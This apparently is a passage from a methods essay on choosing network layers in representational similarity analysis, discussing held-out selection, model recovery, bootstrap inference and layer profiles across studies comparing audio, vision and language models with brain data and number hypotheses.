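In *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025) found that holding out stimuli made almost no difference. They compared 36 audio models with scans of the auditory cortex from two groups, of 8 and 20 people. Everyone heard the same 165 two-second everyday sounds. Each model had between 4 and 33 layers to search.

Their standard score averages the correlation between RDMs across people at each layer, then takes the highest average. As a check, they divided the sounds into five folds, balanced across 11 types such as music, English speech and animal vocalizations. For each person and fold, they chose the layer that fitted best on the sounds outside the fold. They describe the differences as minimal and kept the simpler score.

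Pepino and colleagues assembled one RDM for each person, taking the distances within each fold from the layer chosen for that fold. They then correlated this RDM with the brain's, instead of averaging five separate correlations. As they describe it, the assembled RDM has distances for 2,640 of the 13,530 pairs.

An RDM assembled from several folds can mix layers with different typical distances. For example, if distances average 0.3 at the layer chosen for one fold and 0.8 at the layer chosen for another, much of the variation in the RDM reflects which fold a pair belongs to. If such differences made up half the variance, they would lower an ordinary correlation with the brain by 29%. Pepino and colleagues mention this drawback, but it probably had little effect, because for most models the same layer was chosen across folds and people. Averaging the correlations from separate folds avoids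 the problem.

The small difference here is consistent with the large one in the creativity study, whose data were much noisier. A person who responds to 23 objects provides 253 distances, while a person who hears 165 sounds provides 13,530. If 30% of the variance in both RDMs comes from some stimuli being farther from the rest, the standard deviation of a chance correlation for one person is 0.079 with 23 stimuli and 0.024 with 165. The people in the audio study also heard every sound repeatedly over three sessions, and the analysis kept only voxels that responded consistently. Dividing by a noise ceiling widens the gap further, because it enlarges errors along with scores. With a ceiling of 0.2, an error of 0.02 in the correlation becomes 0.1 in the score.

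The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether holding out stimuli generally lowers scores more or less than holding out people. They do show that the inflation can range from negligible to a third of the score, so a researcher has to measure it in each dataset.

The check supports the audio study's main conclusion, that models which did better on audio tasks also matched the brain better. The correlation was above 0.8 in both groups of people, or between 0.4 and 0.5 for RSA without the weakest models. The search over layers is unlikely to have produced that trend if held-out scores are nearly the same.

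### Studies that held out data from the start

In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) used data from held-out people in their main analysis. They asked whether a network needs category labels to develop representations like those in the human visual system. One set of networks learned to tell individual images apart without labels, and another learned to sort images into 1,000 labelled categories. The brain data came from seven people who saw 40 images and ten others who saw 72.

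For each network and brain region, Konkle and Alvarez chose the best layer using half of the participants and scored it on the other half, then averaged the scores over every way of splitting the group. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the networks trained without labels scored higher than those trained with labels or did not differ significantly from them. After correction for multiple comparisons, the networks trained with labels never scored significantly higher.

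Both kinds of network had nearly the same architecture, so taking each network's best layer without holding out people would still have given both kinds about as many layers to choose from. Holding out people matters more for the study's claim that the networks come close to the noise ceiling on the set of 40 images, where they accounted for between 82% and 94% of the variance that any model could explain. An inflated score would have overstated how close they come, whether or not it changed the comparison between networks.

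Before computing each RDM, Konkle and Alvarez also fitted weights that predict each voxel's response to an image from a layer's activations, leaving that image out of the fit. They therefore held out images when fitting the weights but people when choosing the layer, so a layer could still be chosen partly because it happened to do well on these particular images.

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* takes the opposite approach. Mehta and Bonner chose and scored each layer on different images, but with the same individuals. They wanted to know how many categories a network must learn to distinguish before it resembles the visual system, and found that eight broad ones can be enough to match or exceed training on 1,000. The large datasets they used made it easy to set images aside:

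| Data | Used to choose the layer | Used for the reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of eight people | up to 1,000 images per person | 907 images |
| Recordings from two macaques | 4,450 images | 5,000 images |
| Human judgements of similarity | 370 object concepts | 1,484 object concepts |

For the similarity judgements, Mehta and Bonner split the data by object concept, keeping all of the roughly 14 photographs of each concept together. If they had used some pictures of a dog to choose the layer and others to compute the score, the two parts of the data would not have been independent. For the same reason, all sentences built from one template need to be in the same fold.

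Mehta and Bonner point out two limits of their design. It tests whether the choice of layer carries over to new images, but not to new individuals. They also kept the chosen layer fixed when they resampled the scoring images, so their confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in choosing the layer. Including that uncertainty would require resampling the selection images too and choosing the layer again each time.

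Richter, Kietzmann and de Lange (2024) used separate scanning runs for a different purpose in *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex*. They showed 33 people images that usually followed a particular letter, so that some images were unexpected. They asked whether the brain's response to a surprise grows with the difference between the expected and the actual image in simple features, such as edges, or in complex ones, such as the parts of an object. They used layer 2 of an eight-layer network to represent the simple features and layer 8 to represent the complex ones.

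Richter and colleagues chose layers 2 and 8 using earlier research and separate runs in which no letter predicted the image. In those runs, the early visual areas matched early layers best. But in the main runs, the response to surprise in the early area V1 grew with the difference at layer 8 and showed no significant relation to layer 2. The choice of layers didn't depend on the responses to surprising images, so it could not have produced this result.

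Held-out selection can also mislead because data from one task may not reveal the best layer for another. If Richter and colleagues had kept only the layer that matched V1 best in the separate runs, they would have tested an early layer and probably found nothing. They avoided this problem by testing both layers, and later compared all eight on the surprise responses. Layers 7 and 8 best explained these responses in most of the visual areas.

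In *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, Du, Dai and colleagues (2026) matched the layers of image networks to electrical and magnetic recordings of brain activity. They compared layers on the test data, without holding out separate data for choosing one, and describe the comparison as exploratory. They then used the best-matching layer of one network, layer 28, for their main results, so part of its advantage over the final layer may come from this selection.

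### How stable the chosen layer is

If different subsets of the data lead to the same layer, searching for the best layer can inflate the score only a little. Gröger, Wen and colleagues (2025) test this most directly in *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the Structure Guide You*, a study on connecting vision models to language models. They chose the pair of layers with the highest mKNN and repeated the choice 100 times on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 captioned images. They report that the choice was highly robust, and they used 5,000 images for their main experiments.

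That result doesn't directly apply to a study with 50 sentences, where the full set is half the size of their smallest subset. Agreement between folds is also weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples, because with five folds, any two selection sets share three quarters of their stimuli. In the audio study, each choice relied on 132 sounds, of which 99 were the same for any two folds, so the procedure itself produced some of the consistency that Pepino and colleagues observed.

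Correlated errors also make the choice more stable. Suppose that one layer is truly better than another by 0.02 and that the noise in each layer's score has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the worse layer scores higher 32% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, as they might for neighbouring layers, this happens only 7% of the time.

An unstable choice of layer can be harmless. If ten neighbouring layers fit a hypothesis equally well, the chosen layer will vary from fold to fold, but the expected held-out score will stay the same. Instability matters more when the candidate layers are far apart in the network, or when the researcher wants to make a claim about a particular layer.

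Even a choice that is stable across subsets can depend on how the researcher measures similarity. In the study by Gröger, Wen and colleagues, the layers with the highest CKA were not the ones with the highest mKNN. The researchers trained a simple linear connection between the chosen layers of a vision model and a language model, then used it to classify images without any labelled examples:

| How the layers were chosen | Accuracy on STL-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
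|---|---|---|
| Last layer of each model | 75.6% | 85.5% |
| Highest CKA | 87.9% | 74.5% |
| Highest mKNN | 79.7% | 89.0% |

STL-10 and CIFAR-10 are both sets of images in ten categories. Choosing layers by CKA gave the best layers for one and the worst for the other, so neither score gave the best layers for every purpose.

The depth of the best layer also depends on how activations are read from the tokens. In the creativity study, the best layer most often lay between 15% and 25% of the way through the model when activations came from the last token. When they were averaged over tokens, it most often lay in the final 15%, though a smaller group of models peaked near the start. The best layer's depth was not reliably related to how well that layer matched the brain. Held-out selection can make the score at the chosen layer trustworthy, but the layer's depth is still not a fixed property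 of the model.

### The price of holding out data

Holding out stimuli loses many pairs because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of stimuli. Dividing 50 stimuli into two halves leaves 300 pairs in each, so 625 of the 1,225 pairs go unused. With five folds, a single round scores only 225 pairs.

Scoring on fewer stimuli reduces precision more for the balanced hypothesis than for the unbalanced one. The standard deviation of the balanced hypothesis's chance score at one layer rises from 0.024 on all 50 stimuli to about 0.063 for an average over five folds of ten. For the unbalanced hypothesis, with categories of 5 and 45, it rises only from 0.071 to about 0.082, provided each fold contains one of the five stimuli in the smaller category.

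Repeating the procedure with new folds recovers some of the lost precision, because different pairs of stimuli then fall within the same fold. After 20 random divisions of 50 stimuli into five folds, about 98% of the pairs have shared a fold at least once. But repetition adds no new stimuli, so a confidence interval calculated as if the 20 results were independent would be far too narrow. The same problem arises when people are divided into groups. Ten people can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and Konkle and Alvarez adjusted their tests because these splits all reuse the same ten people.

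The choice of layer is also less reliable, because it uses less data than a search over the full set. A larger selection set improves the choice but leaves fewer stimuli for computing the score. Five folds are a reasonable compromise for small stimulus sets. With thousands of images, as in Mehta and Bonner's study, a single split is enough.

Another advantage of a single division is that the score describes one layer. With several folds, it describes the whole procedure of choosing a layer and then scoring it. Suppose a hypothesis has an average held-out score of 0.20, and three folds chose layer 14 while two chose layer 22. The hypothesis may not score 0.20 at either layer. The result supports a claim that the hypothesis fits somewhere in the network, but not a claim about a particular layer. Researchers who use folds should therefore report how often they chose each layer.

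None of the studies above compares rival hypothesis RDMs on a single network. They all use brain recordings, human judgements or a second network, and most treat the networks as the hypotheses. The loss of a third in the creativity study is therefore a poor guide to how hypotheses about one network would fare, because holding out people dealt with measurement noise, which a network's activations don't have. The audio study is a closer parallel because it held out stimuli, but it had 165 of them, and the noise in its scores depended more on the models than on the form of a hypothesis. With 50 sentences and two hypotheses as different as the balanced and unbalanced ones, the changes could be much larger and could differ between the hypotheses.

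## Does a held-out score identify the right hypothesis?

Holding out data stops the search over layers from inflating a score, but the comparison can still favour the wrong hypothesis. In the earlier example with 32 independent layers, the noisier hypothesis B had the higher best-layer score in 90% of studies, although A was truly better at every layer. Choosing the layers on separate data puts the expected scores in the right order, but B still ranks first in 29% of studies, or 39% if scoring on fewer stimuli doubles both noise levels.

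More data would reduce those percentages, but it helps less when a wrong hypothesis has enough adjustable parts to imitate the right one. Fitting noise lowers a hypothesis's score on held-out stimuli, but adjusting the hypothesis to fit a real pattern does not, even when another hypothesis explains that pattern better.

### Counting wrong winners

Model recovery measures how often a comparison picks the right answer:

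1. Treat one candidate as the truth and generate artificial data from it, with as much noise as the real data have.
2. Run the whole comparison on these data, including any fitting and any choice of layer.
3. Record which candidate scores highest.
4. Repeat many times, with each candidate in turn as the source of the data.

The recovery rate is the share of runs in which the true source wins. With two hypotheses, the rate is worth reporting separately for each. Suppose A wins 95% of the runs generated from A, but B wins only 60% of those generated from B. On real data, A would then win 95% of the time if A is right and 40% of the time if B is right. A win for A would therefore favour A by only 2.4 to 1, whereas a win for B would favour B by 12 to 1.

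*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) reports a recovery test without noise. The study replaced brain recordings with activations from a known network and compared these with six candidate architectures. One candidate had the same architecture as the source but, in nearly every case, had started training from different random weights. Each candidate's score was the highest score among its layers.

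Regression, tested on held-out images, ranked the right architecture first for most of the source layers, but not for several layers in three of the networks. For example, some activations from ResNet18 matched CORnet-S best, which would lead a researcher to infer feedback connections that ResNet18 doesn't have. CKA, which has no weights to fit, ranked the right architecture first for all the networks tested, though sometimes narrowly. The activations had no measurement noise, so noise can't explain the errors.

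### Twenty vision models and 4.5 million judgements

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise. They used THINGS, a dataset in which people saw three of 1,854 pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. They took features from one late layer of each of 20 vision models, so they did not search over layers. The flexibility came from a fitted matrix that could stretch and mix those features.

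If S is the similarity between two pictures after this transformation, the model picks a as the odd one out of a, b and c with probability

exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)).

The more alike b and c are, the more likely the model is to pick a. The number T sets how random the answers are. Avitan and Golan fitted a matrix for each model to 4.5 million human judgements, then adjusted T to match the variability of human answers. (The majority answer of other people predicts a given person's answer 67.8% of the time.)

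Avitan and Golan then used each fitted model in turn to generate artificial judgements. They refitted all 20 models to these judgements from scratch and tested them on pictures left out of the fitting. They ran 600 simulations for each dataset size.

| Candidates | Artificial judgements used for fitting | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models | a few thousand | below 20% |
| 20 models | about 100,000 | below 50% |
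| 20 models | 4.2 million | below 80% |
| 30 models | 4.2 million | about 70% |

Guessing among 20 models would be right 5% of the time. Even identifying the type of training (with labels, without labels, or with images and text) succeeded only about 73% of the time.

Less flexible fitting made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human judgements. On average, the 20 models predicted these judgements correctly 43% of the time without fitting, 49% when each feature could only be stretched, and 55% with the full matrix. The full matrix also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 17 percentage points to 9.

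Fitting also changed which model won. Without it, ViT-L/16 led by almost six points. With the full matrix fitted, CLIP ResNet-50 led ViT-L/16 by 0.3 points. But in the simulations, CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly won on data that other models had generated, so its narrow lead on the human data is weak evidence that it is the right model.

The number of fitted parameters doesn't seem to cause the errors. When Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 features, so that all the matrices had the same size, recovery did not improve. Errors were more common when fitting to the human data had greatly changed the source model's distances between pictures, and when its transformed activations spread over many effective dimensions. Rival models that fitting had changed little were better at predicting other models' data.

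The fitting method may explain part of this, because it penalises changes to a model's original features, apart from an overall change of scale. A model that starts far from human judgements therefore has to relearn a large transformation from limited data, even when the data came from that model, while a rival that starts closer has less to learn.

These recovery rates are probably too pessimistic for a choice of layer. Picking one of 32 layers gives a hypothesis far less freedom than fitting a matrix, which needs a million entries for a layer with about 1,000 features. The rates are too optimistic in another way, because the true model was always among the candidates, whereas in a real study every candidate may be wrong.

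### Nine networks that fitting made hard to tell apart

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, found a similar loss of contrast in brain data. Using scans of 24 people who had seen 62 images, they compared nine image-recognition networks with activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a brain area that responds to objects and faces.

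They fitted each network in two stages. They first found weights for the 100 main directions of variation within each layer, then weights for combining the layers. They tested the result on images and people not used in the fitting.

When only the layers were weighted, the networks explained an average of 21% of the variance that any model could explain. Also weighting the features within layers raised this to 48%, but it made the networks' scores more alike. Before feature weighting, the difference in score was significantly larger than the variation between people in 8 of the 36 pairs of networks. Afterward, the differences in all 36 pairs were statistically equivalent to that variation.

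Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks' similarities matter more than their differences. That may be right, but Avitan and Golan's results suggest that flexible fitting could also have hidden real differences. A recovery test using the same 62 images and a similar level of noise would help decide between these explanations.

Storrs and colleagues weighted the layers in both versions, and the eight differences disappeared only when they weighted the features too. Choosing a single layer is more restrictive than weighting all of them, so it is less likely to erase differences between hypotheses.

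In two studies, similarity scores that fit more flexible mappings were also worse at separating families of vision models, such as convolutional networks and transformers. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared four scores by the difference between average similarity within families and average similarity between families, in standard deviations. The difference was 3.95 for RSA, which fits no mapping, and 2.02 for regression, the most flexible of the four. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found the same decline in separation with flexibility. Both results assume that models from different families represent images differently, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge may not always be true.

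### Weighting layers instead of picking one

Storrs and colleagues' second stage is an alternative to choosing a best layer. The predicted distance between stimuli i and j is

w₁D₁(i,j) + w₂D₂(i,j) + … + w_L D_L(i,j),

where D₁ to D_L are the RDMs of the L layers and no weight is negative. Picking one layer is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. If the distances are squared Euclidean distances, the weighted sum is the RDM of one long list that joins all the layers' activations, with each layer first multiplied by the square root of its weight.

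The researcher finds the weights using only the training stimuli, applies them to the distances among the test stimuli, and correlates the result with the target. If two layers fit almost equally well, the weight can be split between them, whereas the choice of a single best layer may switch when the data change slightly. Weighting also makes sense if a brain area corresponds to several layers.

The disadvantage is that the result no longer describes any particular layer. Deeper networks also get more weights, with 8 for AlexNet and 103 for DenseNet-201 in this study. The extra weights gave them no obvious advantage. The correlation between depth and match was 0.20 with feature weighting and −0.07 without it, and neither was significant across the nine networks.

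Weighting layers is harder to justify when rival hypotheses are about the same network, because each hypothesis would be scored on its own favourable mixture of the same layers. A good score would mean that the predicted distances can be produced by combining layers, even if no single layer contains them.

### When too little flexibility picks the wrong layer

Removing all flexibility isn't safe either. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) simulated brain scans from known layers of AlexNet and tested whether RSA could identify the source layer. Each simulated voxel averaged the activity of nearby units, as a real voxel averages over many neurons.

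When the candidate RDMs correctly accounted for this averaging, a wrong layer scored significantly higher than the true one in 1.5% of cases. The rate was 0.3% when both the people and the images varied and the test allowed for both. These figures count only significant differences, so a wrong layer may have had the highest score more often.

Analyses that ignored the averaging over space or features systematically picked the wrong layer. One of them was flexible about voxel size but wrongly assumed that voxels kept the features separate. Schütt and colleagues conclude that some flexibility is necessary when researchers don't know how the measurement works. But that flexibility has to cover the part of the measurement that is unknown.

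This problem is smaller when the target is an artificial network, because the researcher can read every unit directly. The researcher still has to make similar choices, such as which token to read.

### Testing the difference between two best layers

A difference between two held-out scores needs a measure of uncertainty. The bootstrap provides one by resampling the stimuli with replacement and repeating the analysis on each sample. Schütt and colleagues' toolbox supports what they call selection models, which pick the best of several RDMs on training data and score it on test data. Held-out layer selection works the same way, with one RDM per layer.

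For two hypotheses, one network and 50 sentences, the test could work as follows:

1. Draw 50 sentences at random with replacement. About 32 different sentences will appear, some of them more than once.
2. Divide the different sentences into folds, keeping all copies of a sentence in the same fold.
3. Leave out one fold. On the remaining sentences, find the best layer for A and, separately, the best layer for B.
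4. Score each hypothesis at its own layer on the fold left out, and subtract B's score from A's.
5. Do this for every fold and average the differences.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with a second random division into folds.
7. Repeat everything for about 1,000 resamples.

The spread of the 1,000 differences gives the standard error. The estimate is the average result of running steps 2 to 5 on the original 50 sentences over many divisions. Schütt and colleagues recommend dividing the estimate by its standard error and using a t-test, with the number of stimuli minus one as the degrees of freedom.

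A sentence has zero distance to its own copy in any RDM computed from activations. These zeros would raise every score, so Schütt and colleagues exclude such pairs. Copies on both sides of a split would also leak selection data into the test data. Storrs and colleagues avoided this by never letting the same image appear in both.

Choosing the layers again in every resample includes the uncertainty in that choice, which Mehta and Bonner's confidence intervals left out. Subtracting the scores within each resample accounts for the errors that rival hypotheses share. If both scores have a standard error of 0.05 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.032. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.071, which could hide a real difference.

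The random division into folds adds variation of its own, which would disappear if the researcher could average over every possible division. Schütt and colleagues remove it with a formula. With two divisions per resample, it is

corrected variance = 2V₂ − V₁,

where V₂ is the variance across resamples of the average over both divisions, and V₁ is the variance when using only one. In their simulations, this gave accurate standard errors with just two divisions. Their selection models chose between voxel sizes, though, so a search over layers deserves its own check.

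Small stimulus sets are the main practical problem. With five folds, each test fold in a resample has only six or seven distinct sentences. For the earlier hypothesis with categories of 5 and 45 sentences, a resample contains on average about three of the five sentences in the small category, too few to put one in every fold. Using two folds would help, but would leave only half of the sentences for choosing the layer. Schütt and colleagues found that even for hypotheses that require no fitting, resampling fewer than about 40 stimuli overestimates the uncertainty, which makes the test conservative.

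Researchers also have to decide whether a brain study's conclusions should apply to new people, new stimuli, or both. In one of Schütt and colleagues' simulations, two models were equally good over a large pool of stimuli, but each experiment used only a small sample of them. Tests that accounted only for variation between people found a significant difference between the models in up to 60% of experiments with 40 people. Adding people made these false positives more common, because it measured the chance difference between the models on one stimulus sample more precisely.

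Resampling people and stimuli together has the opposite fault, since it counts measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct this by combining three bootstraps:

corrected variance = 2(V_people + V_stimuli) − V_both.

For example, suppose people contribute a variance of 1, stimuli 2 and measurement noise 1, so the true total is 4. With large samples, resampling people gives a variance of 2, resampling stimuli gives 3, and resampling both gives 6. The formula gives 2 × (2 + 3) − 6 = 4.

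### Why resampling the raw maximum fails

Resampling the stimuli without folds and recording each hypothesis's highest score is simpler, but it inflates the scores when several layers are nearly tied. The observed maximum already includes lucky noise, and each resample adds more.

For L layers with the same true score s and independent normal noise of standard deviation σ, the observed maximum averages s + σ · m(L), as before. If the bootstrap reproduces this noise, each resampled score contains the original noise plus new noise, with a combined standard deviation of √2 · σ. The resampled maximum therefore averages s + √2 · σ · m(L).

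With 32 layers, the observed maximum is 2.07σ too high and the resampled maximum is 2.93σ too high. A researcher who used the gap between them to correct the inflation would subtract 0.86σ, only 41% of the 2.07σ needed.

The problem is even worse for confidence intervals. The table shows how often a 95% interval taken from the middle 95% of resampled maxima would contain the true score, under the same assumptions.

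| Tied layers | Intervals that contain the true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 32 | almost none |

If the layers are exactly tied, more stimuli would narrow the intervals but leave these percentages unchanged. Correlated noise would make the failure less severe. In simulations comparing decision policies, *Empirical Likelihood for Nonsmooth Functionals* (2026) also found that the ordinary bootstrap covers the true maximum far too rarely when two or more options nearly tie. *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) reports too little coverage for the largest of several probabilities at small and moderate sample sizes.

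This happens because the maximum has a kink where two layers tie. If the two layers' scores rise or fall together, the maximum moves with them, but if they move apart, it follows only the higher one. The ordinary bootstrap treats the layer that happened to lead in the sample as if it were truly ahead.

The bootstrap can work for other maxima. In *Bootstrapping Max Statistics in High Dimensions*, Lopes, Lin and Müller (2018) describe the maximum of many sample averages as a case where the bootstrap succeeds under mild assumptions. They measure each average from its true value, so the maximum describes how far noise can push the averages, not the true score of the best layer.

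Held-out selection largely avoids the problem with raw maxima, because tied layers have the same expected score on new stimuli.

### One common layer or two best layers

The researcher could instead score both hypotheses at the same layer. In the made-up example with the numbers 3, 8, 10 and 16, magnitude leads by 0.11 when each hypothesis uses its own best layer. Magnitude leads by 0.53 if both use layer 5, but category leads by 0.52 if both use layer 20.

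All three results could disagree even without noise, because they measure different things. Comparing each hypothesis at its own best layer tests whether magnitude's best fit anywhere in the network is better than category's. Comparing them at a common layer tests which hypothesis better describes that layer.

Comparing best layers also depends more on the form of the hypotheses than comparing at a common layer does. The category hypothesis can't score above 0.83 when the network's distances have no ties, so the magnitude hypothesis could win even if both matched the network as well as they could. Holding out data doesn't change that limit, and neither does using a common layer, but in this example the hypotheses' scores at each layer differ by much more than their limits do.

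Comparing both hypotheses at a common layer also usually makes the difference between their scores more precise, because their errors on the same activations are more strongly correlated. If the two hypotheses truly peak at different layers, using the layer where A fits best would favour A, even with held-out data. A rule that treats both alike, such as choosing the layer with the highest sum of their scores, seems fairer, but here it would pick layer 5 (1.35, against 1.14 at layer 20), and magnitude would win. The choice of a common layer therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the two scores.

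Two different networks compared as explanations of a brain area have no layer in common, so each needs its own. In this case the intended question is often which network's best layer matches the area better, and the appropriate test is to choose each network's layer again in every resample.

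## Evidence from full layer profiles and from layers fixed in advance

A layer profile shows how well each hypothesis fits at every layer, so researchers don't have to choose between comparing the hypotheses at one common layer and comparing each at its own best layer. A researcher who expects a match at a particular layer can instead fix that layer before looking at any scores. Neither method takes a maximum, so neither inflates the scores unless someone then picks out the highest point of the profile.

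### What a peak hides

The made-up profiles below come from networks with eight layers. All five have a best-layer score of 0.30.

| Profile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Spike | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Early match | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
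| Late match | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Plateau hypothesis, untrained network | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

With the plateau, it hardly matters which of layers 3 to 7 a researcher picks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a real plateau, comparing 23 language models in a space built from the networks' derivatives. Similarity between models from different families, measured by CKA corrected for chance, rises from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 and stays there from 60% to 87% of the way through the networks, so calling one depth in that range the best would be misleading.

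A match at a single layer deserves more suspicion than one that spans several neighbouring layers. In most language models, each layer adds to the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so neighbouring layers usually resemble each other. A match at layer 4 alone may therefore be a coincidence, and it should reappear on new stimuli before anyone relies on it. Matches confined to the last layers are more plausible, because training acts on the output most directly. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) tested at nine depths whether image models connect 200 class names with the right classes. The average match stayed within 0.032 of zero in every model through the first 77% of the layers, and the models that did connect names with classes mostly did so only in the last layers.

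The early and late hypotheses tie if each uses its best layer. Their profiles show that one fits better up to layer 4 and the other from layer 5 on, which is probably what the researcher wanted to know. Differences that grow with depth are also easy to miss at a single layer. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures the similarity between language models' representations of the same sentences. At the first layer, the representations are nearly as similar for sentences with scrambled word order as for intact ones, but the similarity for scrambled sentences declines with depth.

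The last row of the table shows that the plateau was there before training, so it can't be evidence that the network learned anything. A permutation null wouldn't reveal this, because an untrained network still responds to properties of the input, such as sentence length.

Untrained networks can even score higher than trained ones. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the middle layers of two language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. The untrained versions resembled each other more than the trained ones did under CKA and under a score that rotates one set of activations onto the other, but the trained versions scored three to six times higher under mKNN. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it shows that the baseline curve has to use the same score as the main curve.

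Researchers can also include the baseline in the analysis itself. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) models brain RDMs with a regression whose predictors include the RDMs of several trained models, the RDM of an untrained model, and stimulus length. The regression then attributes to a trained model only what the untrained model and stimulus length can't explain.

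### Five hypotheses about numbers, layer by layer

Cacioli's study of how language models represent the numbers 4 to 20 is the clearest example of rival hypothesis RDMs compared across a whole range of layers. Two of the five are the category hypothesis and the magnitude (or linear) hypothesis from the opening example. The other three predict these distances between two numbers:

- logarithmic: the difference between their logarithms;
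- additive mixture: the logarithmic distance, plus 1 if the numbers of digits differ;
- multiplicative mixture: the logarithmic distance, multiplied by a constant if the numbers of digits differ.

Cacioli preregistered two comparisons and their order. The additive mixture would be compared first with the logarithmic hypothesis and then with the multiplicative mixture. This prevented Cacioli from choosing the rivals after seeing the results. The main claim required the additive mixture to beat the logarithmic hypothesis in at least half of the "primary" layers in at least three of the five instruction-trained models. The primary layers make up a little over half of each network, for example 17 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B.

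| Model | Primary layers where additive beats logarithmic | Mean lead over those layers | Lead in best-layer score | Primary layers where additive beats multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-trained | 17 of 17 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 8 of 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 17 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 17 of 17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 of 23 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 22 of 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 of 15 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 13 of 15 |
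| Phi-3.5-mini | 17 of 17 | 0.087 | 0.098 | 17 of 17 |
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 17 of 17 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 of 17 |

The additive mixture easily met the criterion, but the criterion was weak. If the two hypotheses were equally good and the noise symmetrical, each would be equally likely to lead at a majority of layers in a majority of the five models, so the additive mixture would meet the criterion half the time.

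Winning at every layer is stronger evidence than winning only at the best-matching layer, but it is weaker than 17 independent wins because neighbouring layers share most of their errors. If the errors in the lead had a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of layers, a given one of two equally good hypotheses would lead at all 17 layers in about 28% of studies. If the errors were independent, it would do so in fewer than one in 100,000.

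Repeating the comparison at other numbers gives more convincing evidence than counting layers. When Cacioli put the extra distance at 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, the logarithmic hypothesis beat the additive mixture in all six models. It also won for temperatures, with the extra distance between "hot" and "cold" values. The additive mixture therefore doesn't win just because it has an extra term. At 100, where two digits become three, the mixture's mean lead was much larger, between 0.16 and 0.48.

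The results at 100 also show that comparing only the best layers can understate the usual difference between hypotheses. In Gemma, the best-layer scores of the additive and logarithmic hypotheses are 0.394 and 0.260, a gap of 0.134. The additive hypothesis's mean lead over the primary layers is 0.279, about twice as large. Since the additive hypothesis never scores above 0.394, the logarithmic hypothesis must average 0.115 or less over those layers. The best-layer gap is smaller because the logarithmic hypothesis scores unusually well at one layer.

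Cacioli reports that the additive mixture's advantage is absent at early and late layers in all the models, so the finding for "every primary layer" doesn't extend to every layer. The comparison of the two mixtures is also less settled than the overall conclusion in favour of the additive one suggests, since the additive mixture leads at only 8 of 17 layers in the instruction-trained Llama.

An untrained baseline would be especially useful here because the way some models tokenize numbers may produce the boundary with little or no learning. Gemma and Qwen split each number from 10 to 19 into two tokens, the first of which is "1", but use a single token for each number from 4 to 9. Even an untrained network would therefore probably place the two-digit numbers close together. This is consistent with Cacioli's view that the format of the input produces the boundary. Llama uses a single token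 for each of these numbers, and those tokens have unrelated random vectors before training, so its boundary effect must come from training.

A similar objection applies to the logarithmic pattern. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites evidence that models represent individual digits in circular patterns, which could make them appear to represent size. None of the five hypotheses predicts distances from such patterns, so finding that the additive mixture fits best doesn't rule out this explanation.

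The peak of a profile also doesn't identify the layer that a network relies on. Cacioli shifted Llama's activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, before the primary layers, this changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger by 0.621. At layer 23, near the peak of the profile, it changed confidence by only 0.058. Random shifts of the same size changed confidence by 0.009 at layer 5 and 0.002 at layer 23. The shifts may have differed in size relative to the activations at each layer, and Cacioli tested only one model, but the result is good reason not to use the peak of a profile to choose where to intervene.

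### What false-discovery control over layers promises

At each layer, Cacioli tested whether each hypothesis fitted better than it would after shuffling the numbers, using 10,000 shuffles. Testing many layers produces some false positives, so the study controlled the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the p-values of the L layers from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 · k/L.
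3. Declare the k layers with the smallest p-values significant.

If a researcher repeated the study many times, the share of false positives among the layers declared significant would average at most 5%, counting a study that declares none as 0%. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence, which are plausible for neighbouring layers.

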